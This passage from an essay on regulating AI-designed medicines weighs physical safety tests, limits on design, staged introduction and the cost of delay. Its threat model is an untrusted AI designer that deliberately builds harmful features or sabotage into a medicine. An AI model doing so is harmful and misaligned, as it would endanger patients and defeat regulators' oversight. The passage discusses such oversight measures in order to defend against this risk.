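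The wider plan to reduce animal testing has already had an effect, according to experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*. They expect it will be hard to expand the plan and to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

Animal studies are an imperfect guide to people, and some replacements may predict human reactions better. But when the designer is untrusted, it matters more whether a test measures a product's effects or predicts them. An animal study exposes a whole living body to the product and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. Tests on human cells also measure reactions to the product itself, but only in that kind of tissue. A computer model can predict only the effects its developers built or trained it to predict.

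Tests on human cells may strengthen review when they replace an animal study, but a computer prediction alone would leave reviewers with one fewer physical measurement. The FDA could accept computer models for ordinary products and still require at least one physical measurement for each major safety question about an AI-designed medicine. That rule would also protect patients from an honest error in the model.

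### Limits on the design

A company can also make an untrusted designer's work easier to check by restricting what it may design. Rivest and Wack proposed something similar for voting systems. If officials considered a system whose results depended on trusting complex software, they should require the manufacturer to submit a formal proof that the software was correct and to meet a much higher standard of assurance.

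Reviewers could give less scrutiny to medicines designed from well-understood components and more to those with unfamiliar components. When the AI system gave a reason for departing from a known medicine, the company's scientists could check that reason by testing a version without the unfamiliar feature. If the simpler version worked just as well, they would use it. This would remove complexity with no visible purpose, whether the designer added it by mistake or deliberately, but it would not remove a feature that was both useful and harmful.

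No one has shown that such limits would stop a hostile designer, and they could exclude good medicines. Heparin, for example, would have failed a requirement for a full explanation. Devlin and colleagues note that its fine structure and true role in the body are still unknown, although doctors have used it since the 1930s. A long record of safe use can be a better reason to accept a feature than a convincing explanation.

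New technologies have no track record and can't always be explained. When regulators assessed the first COVID-19 vaccines, they had little experience with making and controlling mRNA products. A strict preference for familiar components would have favoured older types of vaccine and might have delayed the two mRNA vaccines that Europe authorised first. Limits on design make more sense as a default that a company can depart from if it provides more evidence, especially when patients have no good alternative.

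### Is the protection worth the delay?

The main objection to all this is that delays meant to prevent a hypothetical harm would cause people real harm. Epstein and Niazi warn in their Petrie-Flom Center article that FDA must handle a growing number of drug candidates without becoming a bottleneck.

Whether an extra check saves lives overall depends on the chance that the product is hostile, which nobody can measure. As a rough calculation, suppose the check delays a medicine that would save 1,000 lives a month by one month, and has an even chance of catching a hostile product that would kill a million people. The check then saves more lives than the delay loses only if the chance that the product is hostile is above one in 500. No AI system is known to have designed a medicine to hurt people, so the true chance may be far lower. The objection is therefore strong against any slow check whose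 only purpose is to stop a hostile designer.

Checks that also catch error and fraud would be worth considering even if no AI system ever designed a harmful medicine. Batch release found a faulty vaccine during a pandemic without delaying the supply. Unannounced tests can expose a sponsor that falsifies its results, and records of who received each batch make any recall easier.

Avoiding delay still takes money and effort. European laboratories normally take between a year and 18 months to learn the tests for a new vaccine, but for COVID-19 they had a few months, or in one case four weeks. They worked seven days a week, put less urgent work on hold, and prepared for vaccines that might never reach the market. An agency with 1,000 vacancies could not easily do the same. If FDA added checks without adding staff, it might avoid delaying one product but delay the next.

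The least burdensome measures could apply to every AI-designed medicine. Sponsors could keep design records and samples, and use a different AI system for checking. Regulators could run a few randomly chosen tests during the ordinary review. Staged introduction is easiest to justify when hundreds of millions of healthy people will receive a product and there is no emergency. For a dying patient with no other treatment, a long wait to rule out a remote possibility of sabotage would probably do more harm than good.
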